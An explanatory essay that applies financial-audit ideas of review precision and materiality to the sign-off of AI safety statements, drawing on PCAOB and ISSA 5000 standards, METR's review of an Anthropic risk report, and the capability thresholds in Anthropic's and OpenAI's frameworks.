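# Defining Review Precision for Qualitative AI Safety Judgments

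## What review precision means in a financial audit

Review precision is the size of the smallest error that a review, done as designed, would reliably catch. The idea comes from financial auditing. Managers at a public company review many of its figures before it publishes its accounts. If a manager would be sure to notice a mistake of $1 million but might miss one of $800,000, the review has a precision of about $1 million. An auditor who wants to rely on the review compares that amount with the size of error that would mislead an investor.

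Companies that build advanced AI systems also ask people to review evidence and sign a conclusion, such as "this model has not reached a dangerous capability" or "the safeguards are adequate." A mistake in either conclusion could do far more harm than a wrong payroll figure, but nobody can state the mistake as an amount of money. How much this limits the reviewers depends on what accountants use the amount for.

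### Review controls

A control is a routine step that a company uses to prevent mistakes in its accounts or find them in time. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, describe a management review control as one in which knowledgeable staff review aggregated financial information or estimates for misstatements. A manager might compare spending with the budget, compare this quarter's results with the last quarter's, or ask whether an estimate of an asset's value is reasonable. Fogarty and colleagues interviewed accounting staff at eight public companies and those companies' auditors, and they stress that these reviews depend heavily on subjective judgment. For example, a reviewer under pressure to meet an earnings target may play down bad news.

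Only some controls could catch a particular wrong figure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States, addresses this difference in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's internal controls. Paragraph .23 separates controls that operate across a whole company into three grades of precision.

At the lowest grade, a control has an important but indirect effect. A company whose managers care about honest reporting will probably have fewer payroll errors, but the managers' attitude won't reveal a specific error. Controls at the next grade monitor other controls. For example, a finance director might check each month that the payroll clerks have finished their reconciliations. The director would notice if the clerks stopped doing them, but not if the clerks missed a wrong amount, so the auditor may test the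 clerks' work only a little less. A control at the highest grade is precise enough by itself to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A manager's review might reach this grade if the manager compares the payroll total with a separately calculated figure and follows up any sizeable gap. If that review sufficiently addresses the risk of a payroll error, the auditor does not need to test any other control for the same risk.

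Auditors grade a control on its design and operation, not on its label or the seniority of the person who performs it. To test the design, they ask whether a competent person with the right authority, carrying out the review as prescribed, would catch errors that could be material. To test the operation, they ask whether the reviewer actually carries it out that way. Review precision is part of the design question, which is why the definition says "done as designed", and even a review designed to be very precise is worth little if the reviewer skims.

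Proof that someone signed off a review is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review works, according to the regulator's staff guidance. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013) summarises that guidance and was published by the Center for Audit Quality, a policy organisation that represents US public company auditors. Auditors want to see which differences the reviewer noticed, what the reviewer did about them and what the reviewer concluded. Under AS 2201, auditors can also repeat the review themselves, which the PCAOB ranks as stronger evidence than asking questions, watching the reviewer or reading the paperwork.

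### A worked example: payroll

Another standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, gives the clearest account of how a comparison exposes an error. It governs a type of test in which auditors predict a figure from other data and compare the prediction with the company's figure. It does not govern reviews by the company's own managers, but applying its logic to them is fairly safe because the relevant factors are similar. The staff guidance that the Center for Audit Quality summarised includes the level of detail, the predictability of expectations and the criteria for investigation among the factors that affect a management review's precision. Paragraphs .17 to .20 of AS 2305 cover much the same factors.

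In a simple example, a company has 400 staff who cost an average of $90,000 each, so the reviewer predicts a payroll of $36.0m. This prediction of what the evidence will show, fixed before looking at it, is called the expectation. The accounts show $37.4m, which is $1.4m more than expected. In this example, a payroll error above $1.5m would be material, meaning large or serious enough to change the decision that rests on the statement (here, an investor's decision to buy or sell).

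The reviewer must investigate when the accounts differ from the expectation by at least a set amount, called the investigation trigger. If the trigger is $0.9m, the reviewer has to find out what caused the $1.4m difference, but if it is $5m, the reviewer can sign without investigating. With the $5m trigger, the reviewer would also have signed if the accounts had shown $40.0m, a gap more than twice the size of a material error.

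An auditor investigates a gap of $1.4m, even though only errors above $1.5m matter, because the $36.0m is an estimate. If true payroll in past years was always within $0.6m of the headcount calculation, true payroll this year could be anything from $35.4m to $36.6m. The recorded $37.4m would then be too high by between $0.8m and $2.0m, and an error at the top of that range is material.

The same arithmetic gives the precision of the review. Write E for the amount by which the accounts overstate payroll, and u for the amount by which true payroll differs from the expectation. The reviewer never observes E. The reviewer observes the gap, which is

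gap = E + u, with u between −$0.6m and +$0.6m.

In the worst case, true payroll is $0.6m below the expected figure, which offsets $0.6m of the error. The gap then exceeds the $0.9m trigger only when E is above $1.5m. The precision of this review is therefore the trigger plus the slack in the expectation, $0.9m + $0.6m = $1.5m, which is just enough to catch every material error. With the $5m trigger, the precision is $5.6m, and no overstatement below $4.4m could lead to an investigation.

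A lower trigger would catch smaller errors, but below $0.6m the reviewer would start investigating gaps in years when the accounts contained no error. It is usually better to make the expectation more precise. The PCAOB explains in paragraph .17 that a more precise expectation narrows the range of differences a reviewer should expect, so a large difference is more likely to be a misstatement.

Detail is one way to get there. Monthly figures generally work better than annual ones, and comparisons by location better than company-wide ones, because errors in a total can hide behind offsetting changes. Suppose 20 of the 400 jobs, all in one office, stood empty for the whole year and saved $1.8m, while a second office paid $1.8m to people who do not work there. Total payroll is exactly $36.0m and the reviewer sees no gap. Office by office, the reviewer finds one payroll $1.8m too low and another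 $1.8m too high, and both gaps are well past $0.9m. (Even this has limits against fraud. Managers who can override the company's controls can also adjust the figures until they look normal, and for that reason the PCAOB considers such comparisons alone poorly suited to detecting it.)

When the PCAOB proposed a replacement for AS 2305 in 2024, it reported that its staff had seen auditors develop expectations too imprecise to reveal a difference from the company's figure, so a potential material misstatement could go unnoticed.

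The expectation must also be independent of the number under review. If a reviewer divides the recorded payroll of $37.4m by 400 employees to get an average cost of $93,500, then multiplies that average by 400, the result will match the accounts even if the recorded payroll is wrong. In a letter on the proposal, the Center for Audit Quality (2024) supported the aim of ruling out such circular tests and gave an acceptable alternative, combining last year's audited payroll cost per employee with this year's headcount.

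Once an investigation is triggered, the auditor should ordinarily back up management's explanation with other evidence (AS 2305, paragraph .21). For example, if the payroll manager blames overtime, the reviewer asks for the overtime records.

### Three jobs, and the judgment behind them

In the example, $1.5m is the material amount, the size at which an error matters. The reviewer expected $36.0m, and $0.9m is the trigger, the gap at which the reviewer must investigate. The reviewer needs all three numbers. Without the material amount, nobody could call a $5m trigger too loose. Without the expectation, there would be no gap to measure, and without the trigger, a reviewer could find a reason to accept a gap of any size.

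The review still isn't objective, because people choose each number. In the United States, a fact is legally material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11*, since renumbered AS 2105, required auditors to turn this judgment about a hypothetical person into a specified amount so that they could plan their work.

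A common rule of thumb sets the materiality amount at 5% of pre-tax income. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, examined the amounts that auditors had reported to the regulator and found that auditors did not simply follow this rule. The amounts depended on a company's income, revenue and assets, in proportions that varied with the company's circumstances. Auditors who chose amounts near the high end of the normal range also worked fewer hours and charged lower fees, and in extreme cases their clients more often had to restate their accounts later. These correlations do not prove that a high materiality amount caused the restatements, but they are consistent with the worry that a larger amount lets more errors through.

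Company managers also apply materiality thresholds flexibly. For *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson read correspondence between companies and the US securities regulator about known errors. In most cases, managers called the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin, and they tended to acknowledge this openly. Cases that drew the regulator's questions are unlikely to be typical, but they show that people can know the size of an error and still dispute whether it is material.

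Auditors and their regulator have also disagreed about how high the trigger can be. The 2024 proposal would have barred auditors from setting it above "tolerable misstatement", an amount set for a single account below overall materiality so that several missed errors do not add up to a material one. The Center for Audit Quality opposed the cap, arguing that auditors should use their professional judgment and that a higher trigger can be appropriate when, for example, they combine the comparison with other tests of the same account. The cap never took effect. The regulator's new leaders dropped nearly all pending rule-writing projects in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026), and the November 2026 agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* contains no project to replace AS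 2305.

When auditors find a weak control, they must decide whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that it will let a misstatement through. The PCAOB allows them to do this without expressing the likelihood as a percentage.

People have to commit to the numbers, and an outsider can check them against each other, though this doesn't make the judgments behind them objective. Anyone can see that a $5m trigger is inconsistent with a material amount of $1.5m, without knowing anything about the company or trusting the person who signed.

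### Two safety statements

An AI developer's safety policy may contain a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger protection. One threshold might be the ability to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter on its answers or security for its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run without the filter). A sign-off is a recorded decision by a responsible person or committee to accept a safety statement before a release. They may receive the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can include an expectation and a trigger, but even a long and careful one may have neither.

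In the statement "no threshold capability reached", the threshold partly defines the error reviewers should guard against, which is signing off on the statement when the model already has the dangerous ability. But the threshold is defined in words, and two reviewers may disagree about where "substantial help" begins.

The expectation is missing altogether. Anyone can calculate expected payroll by multiplying headcount by average cost, but no comparable calculation converts a model's size or training into a level of danger. Reviewers could still predict a test score from the scores of earlier models, but the statement does not require this, and they would still have to predict what the model would let someone do.

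The trigger is missing as well. A previous model might have answered 40% of a set of hard laboratory questions correctly, and the reviewers might have expected 50% from the new one, which then scored 65%. If nobody chose beforehand how large a surprise should hold up the sign-off, the committee has to decide whether 15 points is enough when it already knows the score and a release date is approaching.

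Precision is harder to define for "safeguards adequate", because "adequate" does not specify which failure matters. Suppose testers get past a filter in 3 of 1,000 attempts. If each success took an expert a week and worked only once, the filter may be adequate. If one of the three is a trick that anybody could copy from a web page, the filter may be close to useless. None of these numbers serves as a threshold the way the $1.5m does. Auditors have mostly avoided this problem, and the PCAOB conceded in Auditing Standard No. 11 that it is ordinarily impractical to design tests for errors that are material only for qualitative reasons.

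The reviewers could form an expectation about safeguards, for instance that testers will need at least 40 hours to get past the new filter because they needed 20 to get past the old one. But the statement does not require an expectation, and the result would depend on the testers' skill as well as on the filter. The reviewers also cannot set a sensible trigger until they have decided which failures matter, just as the $0.9m trigger was right for the payroll only because somebody had already settled on $1.5m.

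## Deciding which errors matter when there is no amount to compare

Accountants faced the same difficulty when companies began asking them to check sustainability reports. A typical report contains figures, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, alongside claims such as "we have an effective process for finding forced labour among our suppliers." Accountants can measure the size of an error in the tonnage but not of an error in the claim about forced labour, even though the second error may matter more to the reader.

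The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose auditing standards many countries outside the United States have adopted, covered both in its standard ISSA 5000. All 18 IAASB members voted for it, according to the staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024), and national bodies have begun issuing their own editions, such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The standard applies to reports on periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, and to reports on a specific date on or after that day, although firms may adopt it earlier. Most of the first full-year reports under it will cover 2027, so there is little experience yet by which to judge it.

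### "Determine" and "consider"

Under paragraph 98, practitioners (the people who check the report) must "determine" materiality for quantitative disclosures but only "consider" it for qualitative ones. Determining materiality means setting a threshold, such as 5% of the reported energy use. Under paragraph A293, practitioners consider materiality by actively reflecting on factors that could lead to a material misstatement, which does not require a threshold.

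Paragraph 288 of the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that the nature of qualitative disclosures makes it impracticable to determine materiality for them. The board also considers it impracticable to set one amount for a whole report that mixes many topics. Both views came from feedback the board received while drafting, so they are professional opinion, not trial results, but it is hard to see how a threshold such as 5% could apply to a sentence. The IAASB (2026) released further guidance on materiality in June. According to the accounting firm BDO's *New IAASB guidance clarifies the application of materiality under ISSA 5000*, the new guidance keeps the split between qualitative and quantitative disclosures and confirms that practitioners may need several thresholds and judgments for one report.

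Paragraph A300 of ISSA 5000 lists ten examples of factors to reflect on:

- how many people or organisations the matter affects, and how severely
- how several topics interact, and which of them matter most
- the form of presentation, where the reporting rules allow a choice
- the nature of the possible misstatement, for example how a control departed from its design when the report calls the control effective
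- whether the misstatement could affect compliance with the law, including any pressure on managers to reach a target
- what the company has already told its readers, for example about progress towards a goal
- for government programmes, how visible and sensitive the programme is
- where the reporting rules cover due diligence, whether the report omits or distorts what the company did to prevent harm, or whether those actions failed
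- whether the level of detail or the tone of a description gives a misleading picture
- whether the presentation skews readers' perception, as a graph with badly chosen scales can

Several of these apply to AI safety almost unchanged. For instance, managers with a release date have a target to reach, and "the safeguards are adequate" is a claim that a control is effective. But the list only gives practitioners factors to consider, without specifying how severe an effect must be to matter or how to weigh severity against tone.

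The IAASB guide's examples are more helpful. In one, a company aims to make its packaging from at least 50% recycled material and reports 51%. Suppose that is 51,000 tonnes out of 100,000, and the true figure is 49,000. The error is about 4% of the reported tonnage. A practitioner might let it pass under a 5% threshold, which is the top of the range that the accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ use for a fictional company's emissions in *A case study*. Yet the company has missed its goal. If it had reported 70%, the same 2,000-tonne error would not have affected whether it met the goal. The IAASB therefore suggests treating materiality here as a question of "achieve or not", and working backwards to the tonnage that would change the answer.

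Another example is the number of deaths at a mine in a year. A percentage threshold may be inappropriate because readers would probably consider even one death material.

The guide also describes a factory whose regulator would investigate or close it only after ten reported safety incidents. Residents of the neighbouring community, which supplies most of the workers, said that two would affect their decisions, including whether to keep working there. The practitioner uses two as the threshold. All three examples involve numbers, so they don't show how to handle a purely verbal claim, but in each one the practitioner identifies the material error by asking who relies on the statement to make a decision and what would change that decision.

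### What an outsider can check

An obvious objection is that an outsider can't check whether a practitioner followed an instruction to "consider" something, because the practitioner's reflections can't be inspected. With a threshold, the outsider could compare it with the errors that the practitioner let through.

The board treated the choice of verb as important. Elsewhere in the standard, practitioners must "evaluate" whether an engagement meets certain conditions before they accept it. Some respondents found this too demanding, and the board looked at using "consider" instead. Its staff explained in the IAASB paper that the board kept "evaluate" because "consider" would have made the requirement less robust than the one in an existing standard. Under the board's drafting guidelines, someone who evaluates must reach a specific conclusion.

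Respondents to the draft generally supported the split between determining and considering, but asked for more clarity about how much work was involved. CRUF (2023), a forum of investors and analysts who use company reports, wanted the board to strengthen how practitioners evaluate materiality, particularly for qualitative information.

The reply to the objection is that paragraph 102 requires practitioners to document the relevant factors. ACCA and CA ANZ also point to paragraph 69, under which an experienced practitioner with no connection to the engagement must be able to understand the significant judgments from the file. Paragraph 101 requires practitioners to revise materiality if they learn something that would have changed their initial view.

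If the file on a company's climate targets never mentions that the managers' bonuses depend on those targets, an outsider can point to the fifth factor in A300 and ask why. This is a real check, and it works best when practitioners write the factors down while planning, before they find any errors they might want to excuse.

It is still a weaker check than comparing the payroll trigger with the material amount. Two practitioners can list the same ten factors, reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence, and both have complete files. Under paragraph 102, practitioners must record the "basis" for a quantitative threshold but only the "factors" for a qualitative disclosure. An outsider needs to know which facts would have led the practitioner to the opposite conclusion.

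### Materiality relative to a decision

Paragraph A491 of ISSA 5000 offers a partial answer. Practitioners who have found an error may consider how far readers could be expected to decide differently if the information were correct. On this basis, AI safety reviews can define an error as material if correcting it would change the conclusion.

To apply it, reviewers correct the error, change nothing else, and ask whether the committee would still sign. Suppose a committee will clear a model only if it scores below 70% on a set of laboratory questions, and the model scores 65%. A grading bug that lowered the score by 3 points is immaterial, because the corrected score of 68% is still below the threshold. A bug that lowered it by 8 points is material, because the corrected score is 73%. If the model had scored 30%, neither bug would matter. As with the recycled packaging, how large an error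 must be to be material depends on how close the result is to the threshold.

An AI developer has one advantage over a financial auditor here. The auditor has to imagine a reasonable investor, whereas the committee that relies on a safety statement consists of known people, who can say beforehand what would change their minds. (They are not the only people affected, and the factory example is a warning against asking only the regulator.)

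METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, has used severity grades that work in nearly this way. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined an argument by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR graded each of its disagreements by the effect on that conclusion:

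| Grade | Effect of the issue |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant | Adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

Only a critical issue is a material error under the definition above. The middle grade lets a reviewer report that part of an argument is weak without claiming that the conclusion is wrong.

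METR found three minor issues, four significant ones and no critical ones. All the minor issues and two of the significant ones concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff. The other two significant issues concerned threats the argument did not cover. Anthropic had focused on whether the model could fully automate AI research, which it used as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought the proxy was probably sound, but wanted an explicit argument that dangerous automation would not come first in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. METR also pointed out that AI progress could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

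These grades are still judgments, but they are easier to dispute than a bare "we considered it". Anthropic could argue that the missing threat route was "minor" and a critic could argue that it was "critical", and both would know they were disagreeing about its effect on a particular conclusion.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It changed its view because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

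This definition has a weakness when a conclusion happens to be true. Correcting the errors in the argument may never change the conclusion, so no error counts as material, however bad the argument is. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had been insufficient. So the same flaw can be significant or critical depending on what else the reviewer knows. A committee deciding whether to release a model can't know that the following months will be uneventful.

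The definition should therefore refer to the evidence available at the sign-off. Reviewers should ask whether the committee could still sign off based on the corrected evidence, and an answer of "we can't tell" should count as a change. Similarly, ISSA 5000 requires practitioners who can't get enough evidence to qualify their conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, even if they have found nothing false.

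The same change helps when nobody knows the corrected value. If testers used poor prompts, reviewers may suspect that the model could score higher but not know whether it would gain 2 points or 20. The reviewer in the payroll example investigated a $1.4m gap because the error behind it could have been as large as $2.0m. Likewise, the committee should treat the poor prompts as material until somebody repeats the test or gives a good reason why the score could not reach 70%.

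### Small errors that add up

Suppose the 65% score contains three mistakes, each of which lowered it by 2 points. Correcting any one gives 67%, so each is immaterial by itself. Correcting all three gives 71%, and the committee should not have cleared the model.

Practitioners add up the errors to judge whether they are material together. In an example from the IAASB guide, a company reports waste from four sites, and an error above 5,000 units would be material. The practitioner sets a lower limit of 3,000 or 4,000 units for each site, then finds errors of 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units at three of them. Each error is below its site's limit, but they total 5,579 units, so the company's waste figure is materially wrong.

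Errors in an argument have no common unit, and ISSA 5000 doesn't require practitioners to invent one. Paragraphs A489 to A492 suggest listing the errors, grouping those on related topics and checking whether they all err in the same direction. A report may be misleading as a whole if every small error makes the company look better. The working limits are compulsory only for quantitative disclosures, so practitioners have no built-in margin for qualitative errors they miss.

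METR's grades do not reflect how issues accumulate. A claim receives the grade of its worst issue, because one significant issue is enough for "significant" and "critical" requires at least one critical issue. A claim with four significant issues is therefore still graded "significant". METR made up for this in its written assessment, where it called the evidence as a whole inadequate, but a committee that looked only at the grades could miss that conclusion.

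Reviewers should correct all the known errors together before asking whether the conclusion changes. They should also check whether the errors all push the conclusion the same way. Five small errors that all make a model seem less capable are more worrying than five that partly cancel out, and errors in the same direction may have a common cause, such as the team's desire to finish.

### Material errors in the two safety statements

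For the statement "no threshold capability reached", at least four kinds of error could be material:

- **The test under-elicited the model.** Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, with good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. If the testers gave it one attempt at each question and a determined user would give it fifty, the score may be far below what that user could get.
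- **The reviewers omitted a threat route.** They might show that the model can't design a weapon alone and never ask whether it could guide a novice past the hardest step.
- **A proxy gave no early warning.** If a developer tests one field on the assumption that danger will appear there first, and it appears first in another field, the test result doesn't clear the model.
- **The testers examined a different model.** They may have tested an early version that the developer went on to train for several more weeks.

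None of these errors is material in every case. For example, poor elicitation matters little if the model fails even the easiest questions after experts have spent weeks helping it.

For "safeguards adequate", the list could include:

- **A safeguard was not running where the reviewers assumed.** For example, a filter might cover the developer's own chat app but not the connection through which other companies' software uses the model.
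- **The testers were weaker than the likely attackers.** Forty hours of failed attempts by beginners reveal little about what an expert could do.
- **The reviewers counted successful attacks but not how easily they spread.** The earlier example of 3 successes in 1,000 attempts shows why the count isn't enough.
- **Two safeguards shared a weakness.** A safety case might rely on a second filter to catch whatever the first one misses, when the same trick defeats both.

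ISSA 5000 has a close parallel to the first of these. Under paragraph A476, if a practitioner's job includes checking whether a control worked, a description that wrongly implies it worked throughout the period may be a misstatement. In paragraph A493's example, a missing approval for an unimportant transaction may be immaterial by itself but raises doubts about whether the control works elsewhere. Similarly, if a filter was off for an hour on a test server with no users, nobody was harmed, but reviewers should find out whether the cause could also affect the public service.

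ISSA 5000 also counts ambiguous information as a possible misstatement, and an error is more likely to be material if readers could interpret the wording in widely different ways and make different decisions as a result. For example, if one committee member takes "adequate" to mean that the filter stops beginners and another takes it to mean that the filter stops experts, both can sign without agreeing on what the filter does.

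### Wrongly clearing and wrongly restricting a model

Reviewers can wrongly clear a model by concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability it has, or that its weak safeguards are adequate. They can also wrongly restrict a model by concluding that it is dangerous when it is harmless, or that its good safeguards are inadequate.

Wrongly clearing a model is usually worse than wrongly restricting one. It could contribute to many deaths, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A developer can lift a mistaken restriction after another month of tests. But mistaken restrictions also do harm. A biologist may lose a useful research tool, the developer may spend heavily on unnecessary protection, and staff who have seen several false alarms may take the next warning less seriously.

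A simple calculation shows how this affects the evidence a committee needs. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the loss from wrongly clearing it and R the loss from wrongly restricting it. Clearing the model has an expected loss of pL, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)R. Clearing is better only when

p < R / (R + L).

If the two losses are equal, the committee can clear the model whenever p is below 50%. If wrongly clearing it is 99 times as bad, p must be below 1%. Nobody knows L and R well enough to use this as a precise rule, and a committee that could measure them would have little need for a substitute for materiality. But even a rough ratio helps. If wrongly clearing the model is ten times as bad, p must be below about 9%, so evidence that the danger is "unlikely" isn't enough to clear it.

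Materiality should therefore depend on the direction of an error as well as its size. ISSA 5000 allows for severity: the board expects readers to tolerate less error about radioactive waste than about harmless waste. A safety committee could go further and treat an error that hides danger as material if correcting it *might* stop the sign-off, and an error that exaggerates danger as material only if correcting it *probably would* lift a restriction. In the laboratory-question example, if the model scored 65% and a bug had hidden 2 to 8 points, the committee would have to resolve the bug before clearing the model. If the model scored 72% and a bug had added 1 to 4 points, the committee could leave the restriction in place while somebody checked.

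## Written criteria for concluding that no dangerous capability has been reached

Reviewers can't tell whether correcting an error would change a conclusion unless they know what evidence the conclusion needs. A decision criterion is a written condition that must hold before anyone may sign. For the statement "no threshold capability reached", much of the criterion comes from the wording of the capability threshold in the developer's policy. Some of that wording is numeric, but much of it relies on terms such as "significantly" and "meaningful".

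### "Significantly help"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, lists capability thresholds, including one for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

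Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. But it doesn't quantify "significantly", and this row of the table has no baseline (the situation without the model) for reviewers to compare against.

If a criterion doesn't name a baseline, the reviewer's choice of one can decide the result. Suppose 2% of novices could complete a difficult laboratory task with an internet search, 6% with last year's best model and 8% with the new one. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with an internet search, but adds only 2 percentage points compared with last year's model. Two reviewers who agree on these figures could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Updating the baseline with each release is also risky, because five models in a row could each add a seemingly insignificant 2 points, for a total of 10.

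Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. It uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, and the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also describes the attackers, such as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. Reviewers must still judge whether the model could "functionally substitute" for one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

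OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for known weapons too. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In the example above, reviewers would have to compare the new model's 8% with the 2%, and could argue only about whether the increase was "meaningful". In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

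### A threshold with numbers in it

Anthropic has another threshold for models that could automate research and development, including AI research. It will consider this threshold met in either of two cases.

The first case is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of 5. If those staff cost $400m a year, models that could do all their work for $2bn would qualify. Reviewers can easily check the cost limit once they have an estimate. Full substitution is harder to check, because the company is unlikely to test it by having its researchers stop work. Models that could do 95% of the work wouldn't qualify under this case, although they might under the second.

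The second case is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities as a whole improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect. That rate must also be double the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions to the research.

"Double the rate" is easy to misread, so Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9×. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81×. Doubling the 9 would give 18×, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 ÷ log 9).

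In general, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by g, a year at double the rate multiplies it by g². This threshold is demanding. In the example, if computing power still grew only 3×, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81×, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Even with "double" defined arithmetically, whether progress has doubled in speed depends on what is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR's measure, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Only the first figure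 is close to a doubling. The units of such an index also depend on modelling choices, so progress that is twice as fast on one index may not be twice as fast on another.

Reviewers would then have to decide what caused the speed-up. The policy counts a doubling only if it is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automated research and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The speed-up Epoch AI reported roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. If those changes explain the speed-up, it doesn't count, and it raises the rate that any later speed-up must double. For example, if the earlier rate was 1, the later rate was 1.9, and AI contributed little to the research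 in both periods, progress must now reach 3.8 to count as double the fastest rate.

Better records would help identify the cause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. But even a perfect figure wouldn't be enough to determine how fast the research would have gone without AI.

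Anthropic has had to clarify this threshold twice. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and said it meant the rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of AI progress. In July, Anthropic addressed a case in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

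In both cases, readers disagreed about what the number measured, not about its size. Having a number probably helped them discover the disagreement, whereas two reviewers can hold different ideas of "significantly help" for years without noticing.

OpenAI chose a different number for a similar danger. The early sign of its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains this for several months. If AI made progress three times as fast, Anthropic's twofold threshold could be met while OpenAI's late sign was not. The two companies also use different baselines, so reviewers can't convert one threshold into the other just by comparing 2 with 5.

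| Threshold | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | The user's technical background | How much help is "significant", and compared with what |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Baseline of 2023 models; harm on the scale of COVID-19 | Whether the model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist |
| OpenAI: known weapons (High) | Baseline of 2021 tools; the user's technical background | How much help is "meaningful" |
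| Anthropic: automated research | Costs within a factor of 5, or a doubled rate of progress | Which measure of progress to use, and what caused the change |
| OpenAI: self-improvement (Critical) | One-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 | What counts as a generation of improvement |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks (Critical) | No human intervention | How many systems are "many", and how secure is "hardened" |

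A criterion can also be precise about the wrong thing. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, including by automating them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, calls this threshold vague and points out that AI might greatly boost human attackers before it automates their work. Reviewers who looked only for automation could miss that boost.

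### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over how much of a requirement to settle in advance. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the example of a speed limit. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers have decided what is allowed and a court only has to establish the driver's speed. A law against driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because the court must also decide whether that speed was excessive.

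Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether people decide what the law requires before or after someone acts. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply. A rule therefore tends to be better when the same situation comes up often, since one decision covers many cases. When cases are rare and varied, a standard tends to be better because few of them would justify the effort of writing a rule.

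AI releases are frequent, which favours rules, but a new model may be able to do things that nobody considered when writing the last set of tests, which favours standards. Anthropic's policy has moved from rules towards standards. The 2023 version required evaluations every three months, set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and included a 6× buffer, so that tests would give a warning before further scaling took a model over a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with more general requirements and a longer interval. Its reasons were that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to justify an exact buffer.

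These are good reasons, but the old rules made lapses easier to identify, as Anthropic's own review of its first year shows. The company found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the 6× buffer. It judged that neither lapse posed more than minimal risk, but nobody could dispute that they were lapses, because the policy specified the deadline and the size of the buffer. If it had required "timely" evaluations and a "sufficient" buffer, the company could have argued that it had complied.

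In the same review, Anthropic says the rule's three-month interval led its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of improving their methods, and that the three-day delay allowed them to do better tests.

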